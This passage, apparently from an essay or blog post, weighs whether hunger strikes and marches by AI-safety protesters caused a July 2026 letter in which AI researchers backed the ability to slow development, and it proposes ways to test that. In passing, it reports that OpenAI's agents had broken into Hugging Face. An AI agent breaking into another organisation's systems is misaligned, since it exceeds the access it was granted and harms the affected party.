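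The breadth of the shift also points to a common cause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July letter and urged companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. His company was on none of the group's San Francisco routes. If the protests had driven the change, one would expect the companies where people had fasted and marched to move first or furthest. OpenAI did go furthest in practice, but it was also the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

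There is one piece of weak evidence that the hunger strikes contributed to the letter. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, named Hassabis in her comment among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. The strikes contributed something if they helped prompt his answer at Davos and if such statements made employees more willing to sign. Nobody has shown either link, and Hassabis had made other statements by then.

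Mehta's reading list includes *How Social Movements Matter*, edited by Marco Giugni, as a warning of how hard it is to prove that a movement caused the outcomes people credit to it. Better evidence is still possible. Trazzi says he has exchanged messages with one chief executive. Those messages would show that he had access, and they would show influence if the executive later changed a position and gave Trazzi's argument as the reason. Internal messages from before July 2026 would be more convincing, particularly if they showed managers discussing the demand when no incident was forcing them to.

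Researchers could ask the people who signed the July letter when they first supported a slowdown and what changed their minds. They would need to survey signatories who had never met the organisers as well as the organisers' friends. A reader commenting on Mehta's post mentioned one survey of marchers, but it had only 25 respondents, and people who already march are the wrong group to ask whether marching persuades anyone else.
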